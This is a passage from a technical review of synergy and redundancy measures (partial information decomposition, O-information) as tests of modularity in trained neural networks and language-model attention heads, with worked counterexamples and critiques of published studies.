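For XOR, the right-hand side is the full bit. For AND, it is 0.27 bits, while the BROJA synergy is 0.5 bits. This bound needs no solver, and some of the sampling bias should cancel because both terms come from tables of the same size. If the parts are redundant, the bound can be negative and therefore uninformative.

A network with random weights already mixes its inputs, so its neurons can have synergy about the label before training. If a trained network scores the same as untrained copies with the same architecture, inputs and bins, the score is not evidence that training produced or removed modules.

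Comparisons should also account for the total information. *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (Milzman and Lyzinski, 2021) simulated networks in which only some pairs of variables interacted. With a measure that allows negative amounts, the PID terms increased with the variables' information about the target, whether or not the variables interacted. Williams and Beer's original measure was much better at excluding pairs that didn't interact, but seemed to miss some that did. A trained network might therefore have more synergy than an untrained one simply because it has more information about the label.

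This is easy to control for within a single layer, because every division into two parts has the same total information. A researcher can compare a proposed division with random divisions into parts of the same sizes. If the proposed division has much less synergy than nearly all of the random ones, neither the total nor the part sizes can explain the difference. If all the divisions have synergy close to zero, the neurons probably have unique codes or are mostly spare, and the test can't distinguish between divisions.

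A researcher who bins activities should repeat the analysis with a range of bin widths. In the example with x + 0.01z and z + 0.01x, the synergy is one bit over a wide range of intermediate widths and zero at both extremes. A stable range like this is more convincing than a single value, but it doesn't prove that the network uses information at that resolution. One way to check is to round the activities to the same bins while the network is running. If its outputs hardly change, the detail that the bins remove is not essential to its performance.

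The whole procedure is also worth testing on data with a known answer, at the same size as the real data. CVX and BATCH were exact on AND, OR and XOR but missed most of the intended synergy in the 50-dimensional test, so success on small circuits isn't enough. One could shuffle the recorded activities to remove their information about the target, then add either two separate target bits, one to each part, or an XOR spread across both parts. An estimator that can't distinguish these cases at the available sample size can't test whether the network is modular.

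## Results from small trained networks

Most researchers who have measured synergy in trained networks used small ones, often with only ten neurons per layer, which keeps the estimation problems manageable. They wanted to explain learning, robustness or generalisation rather than modularity, so their results need some interpretation before they can be used to assess the hypothesis that modular networks have low synergy.

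### Learning more than one task

Proca and colleagues come closest to testing the hypothesis. They suggest that a network can learn two tasks in two ways. It can use a separate group of neurons for each task, and these groups would then hold unique and perhaps redundant information. Or it can use the same neurons for both tasks and distinguish them by the neurons' joint activity, which would require synergy. If this is right, networks with separate groups should have lower synergy.

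In all their experiments, the parts are pairs of neurons or inputs, and the target is the whole next layer (in recurrent networks, the hidden layer at the next time step). They average the synergy over pairs and report it as a share of the total information. Their main redundancy measure is MMI.

In one set of experiments, an agent in a simulated 3D environment stands on a platform with a pit at either end, one of which contains a reward. Each barrier around the agent is either a wall (0) or a cardboard box (1), and a rule such as XOR determines from these bits which pit is correct. The agent's network has two layers of ten neurons and learns by trial and error.

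After the agents had learned XOR with two barriers, Proca and colleagues added a third, so that the correct direction depended on whether the number of boxes was odd. Synergy rose significantly, although the agents didn't learn the new task perfectly. In a second curriculum, they kept two barriers and lengthened the platform in three stages. The agents learned all of these tasks, but synergy didn't change significantly. Synergy therefore rose when a new task required the network to combine another input, but learning more tasks was not enough to raise it.

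The other set of experiments used recurrent networks with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. In each of four decision tasks, the network receives two stimuli and has to indicate which is stronger. The stimuli arrive through one of two groups of inputs, called modalities. In two of the tasks, the network also has to ignore distracting stimuli in the other modality. A pair of tasks is congruent if both use the same modality and incongruent if they use different ones.

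Proca and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks, either sequentially or mixed together, for 80,000 steps in total. For congruent tasks, the order of training made little difference to accuracy or synergy. For incongruent tasks, the networks trained sequentially partly forgot the first task, while those with mixed training had higher accuracy and synergy. With mixed training, networks that learned incongruent tasks had significantly more synergy than those that learned congruent ones.

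Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy helps networks combine information from different modalities. This explanation fits the agents with three barriers well, but fits the decision tasks less well. None of these tasks requires the network to compare stimuli across modalities. An extra input also tells the network which task it is doing, so the network could in principle use a separate group of neurons for each modality and combine them only when it produces an answer.

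### Two modules can raise the pairwise score

Proca and colleagues did not measure how the neurons divided between the tasks, so their experiments don't show whether networks with separate groups had lower synergy. Their score would also have been a poor test of this, because MMI counts the smaller amount of unique information as synergy.

An example constructed for this reference shows the problem. Suppose all ten neurons in a layer copy one fair bit, f, and the next layer also holds f. Every pair of neurons is redundant, so the average synergy is zero. Now suppose the network learns a second, unrelated task and splits the layer into two modules. Five neurons copy f, five copy an independent bit g, and the next layer holds both bits.

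Of the 45 pairs of neurons, 20 lie within a module and still have no synergy. The other 25 pairs have one neuron in each module. Each of these pairs is the two-bit copy, to which MMI assigns 1 bit of synergy out of a total of 2 bits. The average share of synergy is therefore

```
(20 × 0 + 25 × 0.5) / 45 = 0.28
```

The score rises from 0 to 28% even though the new task has its own neurons and nothing combines the two bits. Under BROJA, the score would be zero.

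We would therefore expect the higher synergy for incongruent tasks whether the neurons mixed the two modalities or separated into modules. Separation is plausible because a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, the source of these four decision tasks, found that distinct functional groups emerge in networks trained on many tasks. Proca and colleagues cite this study but leave open how their own results relate to it.

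They repeated their logic-gate and 3D experiments with Williams and Beer's original measure and found the same pattern, with slightly less synergy. But the original measure treats the two-bit copy the same way MMI does, so this check can't rule out the problem. They used only MMI for the decision tasks. A better test would be to remove neurons one at a time to find which task each one serves, then calculate the BROJA synergy between the groups.

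### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, with a fixed probability. Because any neuron may be switched off, dropout should encourage the network to store important information in more than one neuron. Proca and colleagues tested this with networks trained to output either the XOR of two input bits or a copy of the first bit. Each network had two hidden layers of ten neurons and a dropout probability of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. To estimate the information, the researchers sorted each neuron's activity into three bins.

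Dropout significantly increased the share of redundant information in the hidden layers for both rules. In the networks that only had to copy the first bit, dropout reduced both the redundancy and the synergy of the inputs, which suggests that these networks discarded more information about the irrelevant second bit. The XOR networks, which need both bits, kept this information.

The PID terms sum to a fixed total, so when redundancy rises, unique information or synergy must fall. If synergy falls, the network would rate as more modular on a score based on low synergy, even though it has gained spare copies of information rather than a clearer division of labour. If unique information falls instead, the network has become less specialised. Researchers comparing networks trained with and without dropout should therefore report all the PID terms rather than synergy alone.

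Width may have a similar effect to dropout, as the lack of vulnerable information in Gutknecht and colleagues' image-compressing network suggests.

### Removing and retraining synergistic neurons

If synergy matters to a network's performance, removing the most synergistic neurons should reduce it more than removing the least synergistic ones. Proca and colleagues calculated each neuron's average synergy with the other neurons in its layer. After training, so that the network couldn't adjust, they removed neurons one by one from either end of the ranking.

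Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, especially in the XOR networks, which remained fragile even when trained with dropout. The copying networks trained with dropout could lose over half of their neurons, starting with the most synergistic, before performance suffered. Results were similar in networks with 20 neurons per layer.

This experiment doesn't show that synergy itself makes a neuron important. A neuron that never activates has no synergy with any other, so it always ranks among the least synergistic, and removing it does no harm. Ranking neurons by their mutual information with the target would also put such a neuron near the bottom. Testing whether synergy adds anything beyond mutual information requires comparing the two rankings.

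Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) made this comparison with a different test in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*. They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. All reached at least 96% accuracy. In each layer, they searched for the group of neurons that, together with the label, had the most negative O-information. They then reset the selected neurons to their initial weights and retrained them while keeping the other neurons frozen.

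Accuracy fell less with these groups than with neurons chosen at random or by their individual mutual information with the label. The two rankings by individual information did about as well as random choice. So the O-information identified something useful that the neurons' individual scores didn't capture. But a group can be important without being a module, and the test didn't measure whether the selected neurons worked independently of the rest.

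*Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) examined damage to the input instead of the network. It used six pretrained image classifiers of ordinary size, from AlexNet to DenseNet121. The parts were randomly sampled pairs of neurons from each network's last pooling layer, with their activities sorted into ten bins, and the target was the correct label. The networks then classified images with eight kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at four levels of severity.

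Networks with a higher share of redundancy on clean images had steadier accuracy across the corruptions. The rank correlation between redundancy and the variation in accuracy was −1 on both datasets. Accuracy tended to vary more in networks with more synergy, but this relationship was weaker and differed between the datasets. The sample contains only six networks, and they differ in many ways besides redundancy. For example, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 have connections that skip layers, which may explain both their redundancy and their robustness.

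The study names Williams and Beer's original measure but gives the formula for MMI, so a pair's unique information is the difference between the two neurons' mutual informations. The reported share of unique information therefore measures how unequal the neurons are in mutual information, not how specialised they are.

### Changes during training

In an early precedent for these experiments, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) applied PID to pairs of neurons in Boltzmann machines, which are networks that learn to generate data like their training data. The neurons' information was mostly redundant at first and became more unique later in training. Results from Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that larger combinations of neurons, which analyzing pairs misses, are important early in training. However, Proca and colleagues cite the 2017 study in support of using pairs, because it found more redundancy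 and synergy in small groups of neurons than in large ones.

Ehrlich and colleagues analysed whole layers of five neurons instead. They trained 20 networks on MNIST. Each network had seven layers, which narrowed from 784 inputs to three successive layers of five neurons, then widened to ten outputs. They used eight activity levels per neuron, the correct label as the target and shared exclusions as the redundancy measure.

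Representational complexity (the average number of neurons one must read together) fell during training and was lower in later layers. In ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it stayed level until about epoch 10 and then fell close to its minimum of 1. These networks correctly classified 99.9% of the training images but only 68.9% of the test images. Since Ehrlich and colleagues used the training images for the main analysis, the low complexity partly describes how the networks stored images they had memorised. For the MNIST networks, they also checked test images and found that complexity late in training was consistently higher than on the training images.

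Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the output format forces the information into single neurons by training other MNIST networks with four output neurons that spell out the digit in binary. This code has a complexity of 1.46. The standard format, in which each of the ten output neurons stands for one digit and only the correct one is on, has a complexity of 1. In the binary networks, the complexity of the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten epochs and then fell below 1.46, so these layers weren't merely copying the output format.

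The trend also held in a wider layer of ten neurons with four values each. Complexity fell whether the researchers combined the neurons into five pairs or analysed random samples of five, although the samples gave much more variable results.

The result shows that combinations of neurons become less important for reading the label, which is the kind of change that would raise a score based on low synergy. But low complexity doesn't show that these layers contain modules, because complexity is 1 whether five neurons all hold the same information or each holds different information.

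Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, report a more complicated pattern. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network learns its training examples early but becomes good at new ones only much later, often suddenly. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 97 + 13. "Modular" here refers to the arithmetic, not to modules in the network.

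Clauw and colleagues trained five networks per setting, each with 250 hidden neurons, on 40% of all pairs of numbers. They sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activity, then calculated the O-information for every combination of groups. They used the lowest value as the synergy score and the highest as the redundancy score. The calculation did not include the answer or the network's output.

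With little weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training, they distinguish five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | Not yet generalising |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Test loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | Not yet generalising fully |
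| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy rises |

With stronger weight decay, the network went straight from emergence to decoupling and generalised sooner. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network first combines many features and then removes the combinations it doesn't need. They also suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking, but they compared only a few settings and say the idea needs statistical tests on a wider variety of models.

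Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons cause generalisation by training them alone, with all the others set to zero. With stronger weight decay, this smaller network generalised in fewer epochs than the original. But in the networks that went straight to emergence, the neurons outside the synergistic group did almost as well, as Clauw and colleagues acknowledge. This is weak evidence that the synergistic neurons have a special role, and it does not indicate a boundary between them and the rest.

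*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) found a similar shift towards redundancy in a different type of model, the tensor network, which represents a very large table of numbers as a set of small, linked tables. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the O-information of the model's output scores became positive around the transition that led to grokking. On hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, the O-information remained negative and the model generalised less well.

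These studies use different measures, but they all found that the balance shifts away from synergy late in training. Tax and colleagues found more unique information, while the two grokking studies found more redundancy. This difference matters more for modularity than the shared decline in synergy, because a modular network with a division of labour should have unique information, while a network full of duplicates should have redundancy. Representational complexity can't distinguish these two outcomes because it treats unique and redundant information alike. O-information can't either, because it gives only the net balance between redundancy and synergy.

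### Early and late layers

The studies conflict on which layers are the most synergistic.

| Study | Parts | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Single neurons with eight levels | Label | Later layers have lower complexity |
| Proca and colleagues | Pairs of inputs or neurons | Next layer | Synergy is highest between the inputs and the first layer |
| Clauw and colleagues (2022) | Groups of neurons, recorded before the activation function | Label, included in the set | Redundancy dominates the first layer and synergy the last |

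Proca and colleagues call their layer results preliminary. The logic-gate networks have two inputs, which form only one pair, while each hidden layer has 45 pairs of neurons. Proca and colleagues did not control for this difference.

Clauw and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that early neurons detect general features such as edges, while later ones specialise for the classification task. They note that it seems to contradict earlier work by Liu, Amjad and Geiger, who found redundancy in the last layers. They attribute the difference to the earlier method, which related each neuron to only one other variable at a time. However, Clauw and colleagues' result also conflicts with that of Ehrlich and colleagues, who used the same dataset and target but analysed all the neurons in a layer together.

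The choice of summary could account for the conflict. Suppose a last layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and only the correct neuron is on. If the digits are equally common, the O-information can be calculated exactly for this reference:

| Variables in the set | O-information |
|---|---|
| Ten neurons | −1.95 |
| Ten neurons and the label | +1.37 |

Without the label, the O-information is negative because any nine neurons determine the tenth, much as any two variables determine the third in the XOR circuit. Adding the label to the same layer's neurons makes it positive, because the label duplicates information they already hold. So a positive O-information among a model's outputs, as in the tensor-network study, is not a general sign of accurate predictions.

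Clauw and colleagues did include the label in 2022, so by this calculation a last layer of this kind should look redundant. Their estimator may explain why it didn't. They used a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable's values with normally distributed values in the same order and then treats all the variables as jointly Gaussian. If they entered the digit labels as the numbers 0 to 9, each neuron would seem to carry little information about the label. The neuron for 5 is on in the middle of the range and off on both sides, so its correlation with the label is close to zero. Even the neurons for 0 and 9 have correlations of only about 0.52 in magnitude. Yet a weighted sum of all ten neurons gives the digit exactly. A Gaussian estimate therefore attributes much of the information to the combination of neurons, which tends to make the O-information negative.

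This explanation is possible but not established, since real neurons are never so tidy. The search method could also contribute, because a layer of 20 neurons has 38,760 groups of six, and the lowest of that many noisy estimates will often be negative by chance. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how negative the lowest estimate gets by chance alone.

The result from Ehrlich and colleagues is easier to trust on how the label is stored, because they quantised the networks during training and calculated complexity directly from the training images. But the layers had five neurons, and the redundancy measure allows negative amounts. Repeating the analysis with BROJA on pairs of groups would be more relevant to modularity.

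### No comparison with an independent measure of modularity

None of the four studies by Proca, Ehrlich and Clauw and their colleagues compared its synergy values with an independent measure of modularity. They did not report Q, score clusters of strongly connected neurons as modules, or test whether different groups of neurons serve different tasks. It is therefore unknown whether their networks with the least synergy were also the most modular.

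Ehrlich and colleagues compared representational complexity with two other quantities. The first, by Reing and colleagues, is another measure of how many neurons hold a piece of information together. The second, local intrinsic dimension, estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a layer's activity near a given point. Both ended lower than they began but, unlike complexity, did not fall consistently from layer to layer. Both describe a layer as a whole, so neither measures modularity.

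Clauw and colleagues came closer to making the comparison in 2022, when they proposed dividing larger networks into modules by their weights with spectral clustering, which groups strongly connected units. They wanted to make the search for synergistic groups easier, not to test whether synergy reflects modularity. The 2024 study instead grouped neurons by the similarity of their activity and left spectral clustering for future work.

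The best indirect evidence comes from dropout. As Proca and colleagues point out, *Clustering units in neural networks* had already found that dropout makes neurons form clearer clusters, because their activities become more similar. Dropout therefore seems to raise both redundancy and a functional measure of modularity. But the two results come from different networks, and duplicated neurons could produce both without a division of labour.

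## Results from language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues computed a modularity score from their synergy and redundancy values, which the studies of small networks did not do. In several open language models, they found that a graph of redundant links between attention heads was more modular than a graph of synergistic links. This seems to support the hypothesis that low synergy is a sign of modules, but the result depends heavily on how they calculated synergy.

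### From attention heads to a synergy rank

The study used 60 prompts, ten for each of six kinds of task, and each model wrote a 100-token response to every prompt. For each prompt, the norms of each head's outputs (or each expert's, in DeepSeek V2 Lite) therefore formed a series of 100 numbers.

They then analysed the heads in pairs. Let A and B be the activities of two heads at one token, and A′ and B′ their activities at the next. Ordinary PID divides the total information, I(A,B;A′,B′), into four terms, according to whether it is available only from A, only from B, from either, or only from both together. Integrated information decomposition also divides it in the same four ways for A′ and B′, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. For example, information that is only in A at one token but in each head at the next has been copied.

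Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the 16 terms. Persistent redundancy is information that each head provides on its own, both now and at the next token. Persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together provide, both now and at the next token.

For each head, they averaged these two values over all pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. The result only compares heads with each other, so every model has a most synergistic half, whatever its heads do. Suppose three heads have synergies of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 bits and redundancies of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 bits. The first head ranks as the most "synergistic", although its redundancy is many times larger than its synergy.

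### Independent heads can look synergistic

The paper's methods section gives the formula for Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI. (Rosas co-wrote both papers.) Both measures give one bit of synergy for the two-bit copy, where there should be none. In a decomposition with 16 terms, the error can be larger.

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the MMI formula for this case. The information shared by several sources and several futures is the smallest mutual information between any one source and any one future. We can apply this to KEEP-KEEP, the earlier circuit in which two unconnected nodes each keep their own fair bit. We calculated the values below for this reference.

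| Source | (A′, B′) together | A′ | B′ | Shared by A′ and B′ | Only in A′ and B′ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared by A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the usual synergy calculation applied to the futures: the first value minus the next two plus the fourth. Applying the same calculation to the sources, down the last column, gives the persistent synergy:

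```
persistent synergy = 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits
```

MMI assigns the circuit 2 bits of persistent synergy, equal to all the information it has, even though the nodes are independent. The other 15 terms, some of which are negative, add up to zero. The persistent redundancy is also zero. If the two nodes instead hold copies of the same bit, the persistent redundancy is 1 bit and the persistent synergy is zero.

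If two heads are independent and each one's activity carries some information about its own next activity, their persistent synergy is twice the smaller of the two amounts of information. A high synergy-redundancy rank may therefore mean that a head interacts strongly with other heads, or only that its norm varies independently of theirs.

### Synergistic middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the ranks within each layer and found that the middle layers had the highest averages, and the early and late layers the lowest, in Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite. They call the middle layers a "synergistic core" and compare them with the human brain, where Luppi and colleagues had found more synergy in regions associated with complex thought than in sensory and motor regions.

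To find out whether the pattern comes from training, they examined Pythia-1B, whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. The pattern was absent at the earliest stages and emerged gradually, which is good evidence that the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it. But training could also make heads more different from each other, and by the calculation above, more independent heads would get higher ranks even if they didn't combine any information.

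Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models working on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the heads with the most persistent synergy were mainly in layers 11 to 23. They also found that the synergistic and redundant heads formed separate clusters on the harder of two sets of science questions but were mixed on the easier set.

Zhang and colleagues call persistent synergy "abstract" and persistent redundancy "memory", and describe the change between the two sets of questions as a phase transition. Two levels of difficulty are too few to establish an abrupt transition. They used MMI and the same norms, pairs and terms as the first study, so their results make it more likely that the pattern is real but don't help explain it.

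A simple control would pair one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. This keeps each head's memory but removes any interaction between them. If the middle layers still had the highest ranks, the pattern would not be evidence of integration.

### Damaging the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic heads matter to a model's behaviour. They switched off heads in order of rank, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the damaged model's predictions with the original's. Both models read the same text, which the original had written, so an early difference in wording couldn't grow into a larger one. At each token, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

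```
divergence = Σ p(token) log [ p(token) / q(token) ]
```

Here p is the original model's probability and q is the damaged model's. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the predictions more than switching them off in random order. The researchers repeated the random-order test five times.

In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much further than when they did the same to randomly chosen heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

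The comparison with random heads shows that the ranking identifies important heads, but there are at least two possible explanations. The model may need these heads to combine information, or each head may do a separate job that no other head can take over. In either case, damaging redundant heads would do the least harm. The ranking also favours middle layers, so the result may reflect where the heads are. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layers would help rule this out.

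Previous research has found that models can often lose middle layers with little effect. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this is because those studies used tasks that don't require much integration. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how the same damage affects tasks that need different amounts of integration.

Removing heads both separately and together can provide evidence of integration. Suppose that removing either of two heads lowers a test score by 30 points. Removing both lowers it by 60 points if the heads do separate jobs worth 30 points each, but by only 30 if they do one job that needs both. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make comparisons of this kind across combinations of heads in a known circuit of GPT-2, an early language model. They report that their method distinguishes redundant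 backup heads from pairs of heads that work synergistically.

### Training the synergistic heads

If synergistic heads are important for reasoning, training them might improve a model more than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They trained each version five times with supervised learning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, and five times with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for its own attempts.

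With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical variation between runs. It was about 1.4 compared with random heads and about 5.0 compared with redundant heads. These values are large, but a g of 5 can correspond to a small gain in accuracy if the runs vary little. With supervised learning, the three methods did not differ significantly.

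Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this contrast to earlier findings that supervised learning encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. Riedl and Rosas conclude that reinforcement learning is needed to "unlock" synergistic representations. Both explanations go beyond the evidence, because the two types of training used different datasets and the experiment covered only one model and one benchmark. The researchers also reported the best of six evaluations for each reinforcement-learning run, which tends to overestimate performance. This applied to all three methods, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

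The results suggest that the rank is useful for choosing which heads to train. But the synergistic half again contains many heads from the middle layers, so training those layers without regard to synergy might work equally well.

### The modular graph of redundant links

The result closest to the question of modularity comes from two graphs whose nodes are the attention heads. Links are weighted by the heads' persistent synergy in one graph and by their persistent redundancy in the other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the graphs by modularity and by global efficiency, which measures how closely connected the nodes are. Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between them, where stronger links count as shorter.

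In every model that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined, the redundancy graph was more modular and the synergy graph more efficient. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that efficient links help the synergistic core integrate information, while the redundant periphery consists of more cohesive groups. But both graphs describe links among a model's heads in general, so comparing the graphs does not directly compare middle heads with early and late ones.

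An example constructed for this reference shows that the same contrast can arise without any integration. The example has six heads in two independent groups. Heads 1, 2 and 3 have identical activity, and so do heads 4, 5 and 6. Each head's activity carries the same amount of information about its own next activity. As calculated above, under MMI, only pairs within a group have persistent redundancy and only pairs from different groups have persistent synergy.

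| Graph | Links | Highest Q | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 6, all within the groups | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Synergy | 9, all between the groups | 0 | 0.8 |

The redundancy graph is more modular and the synergy graph is more efficient, as in the language models. But the synergy graph is efficient only because MMI links every head in one group to every head in the other, even though the groups are independent. A search for modules that chose the division with the least persistent synergy between its parts would reject the correct division, because all the synergistic links cross it.

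The redundancy graph identifies the two groups, but only because the heads within each group have the same activity. It therefore works much like a correlation graph, so the objection from the ducks and shadows also applies to it. Conversely, heads that work together on one job could fall into different clusters if their norms vary independently.

A modularity score also needs a baseline, because even random graphs can have a positive Q. *Distributed Specialization*, a study of neurons that help language models process rare words, uses a control group as its baseline. The specialised neurons had a Q of 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for the control group, so there was no clear evidence that they formed modules. Comparing a model's synergy and redundancy graphs shows which has the higher Q, but not whether either score is higher than chance.

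The graph result therefore describes how links between pairs of heads cluster. A test of the hypothesis would have to treat whole clusters as parts, measure the synergistic information they carry about the model's output, and check whether they perform separate functions.

### Riedl and Rosas on synergy in language models

Riedl and Rosas present the study as a leading example of how to test claims about emergence in AI. Researchers often call a behaviour emergent when it seems to be more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas argue that a system has emergent properties only if its parts have synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task, which is a condition that can be tested.

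They rank evidence for such claims on five levels: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and using it to make predictions. They credit the language-model study with the first four. The study used the ranks of the heads to detect synergy and locate it in the middle layers, the damage experiments to identify its causal role, and the training experiment to control it. They add that the synergy scores cover only pairs of heads.

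The case for the higher levels is weaker if the synergy scores mainly reflect independence. Damaging or training a head changes everything it does, so the effect can't be attributed to its synergy alone. The target is also a problem, because a head's next norm is not in itself an outcome relevant to the task. Riedl and Rosas accept the parts' joint future as the target in a test of "emergence capacity", but this tests only whether a system could support some emergent property.

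Their own recommendations would address several of these weaknesses. Besides a second time step, they recommend comparing the results with shuffled data and using a second redundancy measure from a different family that could disagree with the first. They also recommend testing the method on circuits with known answers, including one with only unique information, for which MMI and BROJA give different results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared trained models with early stages of training and synergistic heads with random ones, but did not report the recommended checks.

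*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses BROJA's definition of unique information to study how written reasoning steps contribute to a language model's answer. The sources in its decomposition are pieces of text, so the results don't show whether a network has modules. A similar approach could provide a second measure for pairs of attention heads.

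Riedl and Rosas also predict that models trained to reason step by step should need less synergy at each step, because they can write down intermediate results. They propose testing this by comparing the synergy-redundancy ranks of a reasoning model and an ordinary one. However, the difference between a head's two ranks averages zero across the heads in any model, so the ranks could show that synergy is distributed differently in the two models, but not that one has less of it. The test would need the synergy values themselves, preferably as a share of the total information.

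### Triples of attention heads

Studying triples of attention heads could detect information that requires three heads, which studying pairs can't. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports that all the triples examined in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama were redundant, though the analysis covered only the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT.

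Bouchaffra ran each model on 500 GSM8K problems and recorded which tokens received the most attention from each head. The sequence of these tokens' positions served as the head's state for that problem. The score for a pair of heads is their mutual information, and the score for three heads i, j and k is

```
H(i,j) + H(i,k) + H(j,k) − H(i) − H(j) − H(k) − H(i,j,k)
```

Like co-information, this score is only a net balance. It is negative when redundancy outweighs synergy.

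A more serious problem is that nearly all pairs of heads in BERT have a score of 6.215. Bouchaffra's scores use natural logarithms rather than base 2, and 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that a sample of 500 problems can have. A head reaches it only if its state is different for every problem. The heads therefore appear to have a unique code for each problem, like the neurons that identify every input, so the state of any head determines the state of any other within the sample.

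The triples have the same problem. If three heads all have unique codes, every entropy in the formula is 6.215, so the score is −6.215 whether or not the heads are related. Bouchaffra reports a score of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2. Head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest pair scores are about 5.4. If heads 0 and 2 have unique codes, the formula reduces to −H(1), so the score is probably just the negative of head 1's entropy.

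Shuffling the problems separately for each head would remove any real relationship between the heads, but it would not change scores produced by unique codes. The reported scores are therefore not good evidence of redundancy.

Bouchaffra also removed the heads with the lowest importance scores, where a head's importance is its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with each of the other heads in the layer. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. If the other 11 heads in a layer have unique codes, a head's importance is 6.5 times its entropy. In that case, the method removes the heads whose attention patterns vary least between problems, which may be a sensible way to shrink a model. But these heads have the least mutual information with the others, so if mutual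 information measured redundancy here, the method would remove the least redundant heads.

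## Checking a synergy score against interventions and known modules

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off attention heads and measured the effect on a model's output, which shows whether a head is important. A researcher can instead test whether two parts are separate by changing the activity of one and seeing whether the other responds. If synergy is a good measure of modularity, parts with low synergy should barely respond to each other. Researchers can also check the measure by calculating synergy in networks whose modules are already known.

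### Replacing one part's activity

In their forum post, CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq proposed an intervention of this kind to get around the fact that a trained network is deterministic. Once we know its input, we know the activity of every part, so no part can add information about another. Yet parts can still send each other useful results. Suppose Bob knows a large number, and Christine works out its prime factors and tells him. The number determines its factors, so Bob gains no Shannon information, but he no longer has to do the calculation himself.

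To measure how much part B sends to part C, they suggest three steps:

1. Run the network on its training inputs and record how often each pattern of activity occurs in B.
2. Run the inputs again, but replace B's activity each time with a pattern drawn at random from this record, whatever the input is.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the inserted patterns and C's activity.

```
I(B → C) = Σ p(b) p(c|do(b)) log₂ [ p(c|do(b)) / Σ p(b′) p(c|do(b′)) ]
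```

Here p(c|do(b)) is the probability that C has activity c when we set B to b. The outer sum runs over b and c, and the inner one over b′. The random draws keep B's usual signals but break their link to the input. CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq had tried the measure only on a simple coin-toss example and had no proof that it was correct. The formula matches the "information flow" in Ay and Polani's *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006).

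Suppose A is a fair bit, B copies A, and C copies B. Knowing A determines both B and C, so I(B;C|A) is 0. But if we replace B with a new coin flip, C still copies it, so I(B → C) is 1 bit. If B and C instead both copy A and have no connection to each other, they still have 1 bit of mutual information, but replacing B has no effect on C, so I(B → C) is correctly 0.

### Effects that cancel on average

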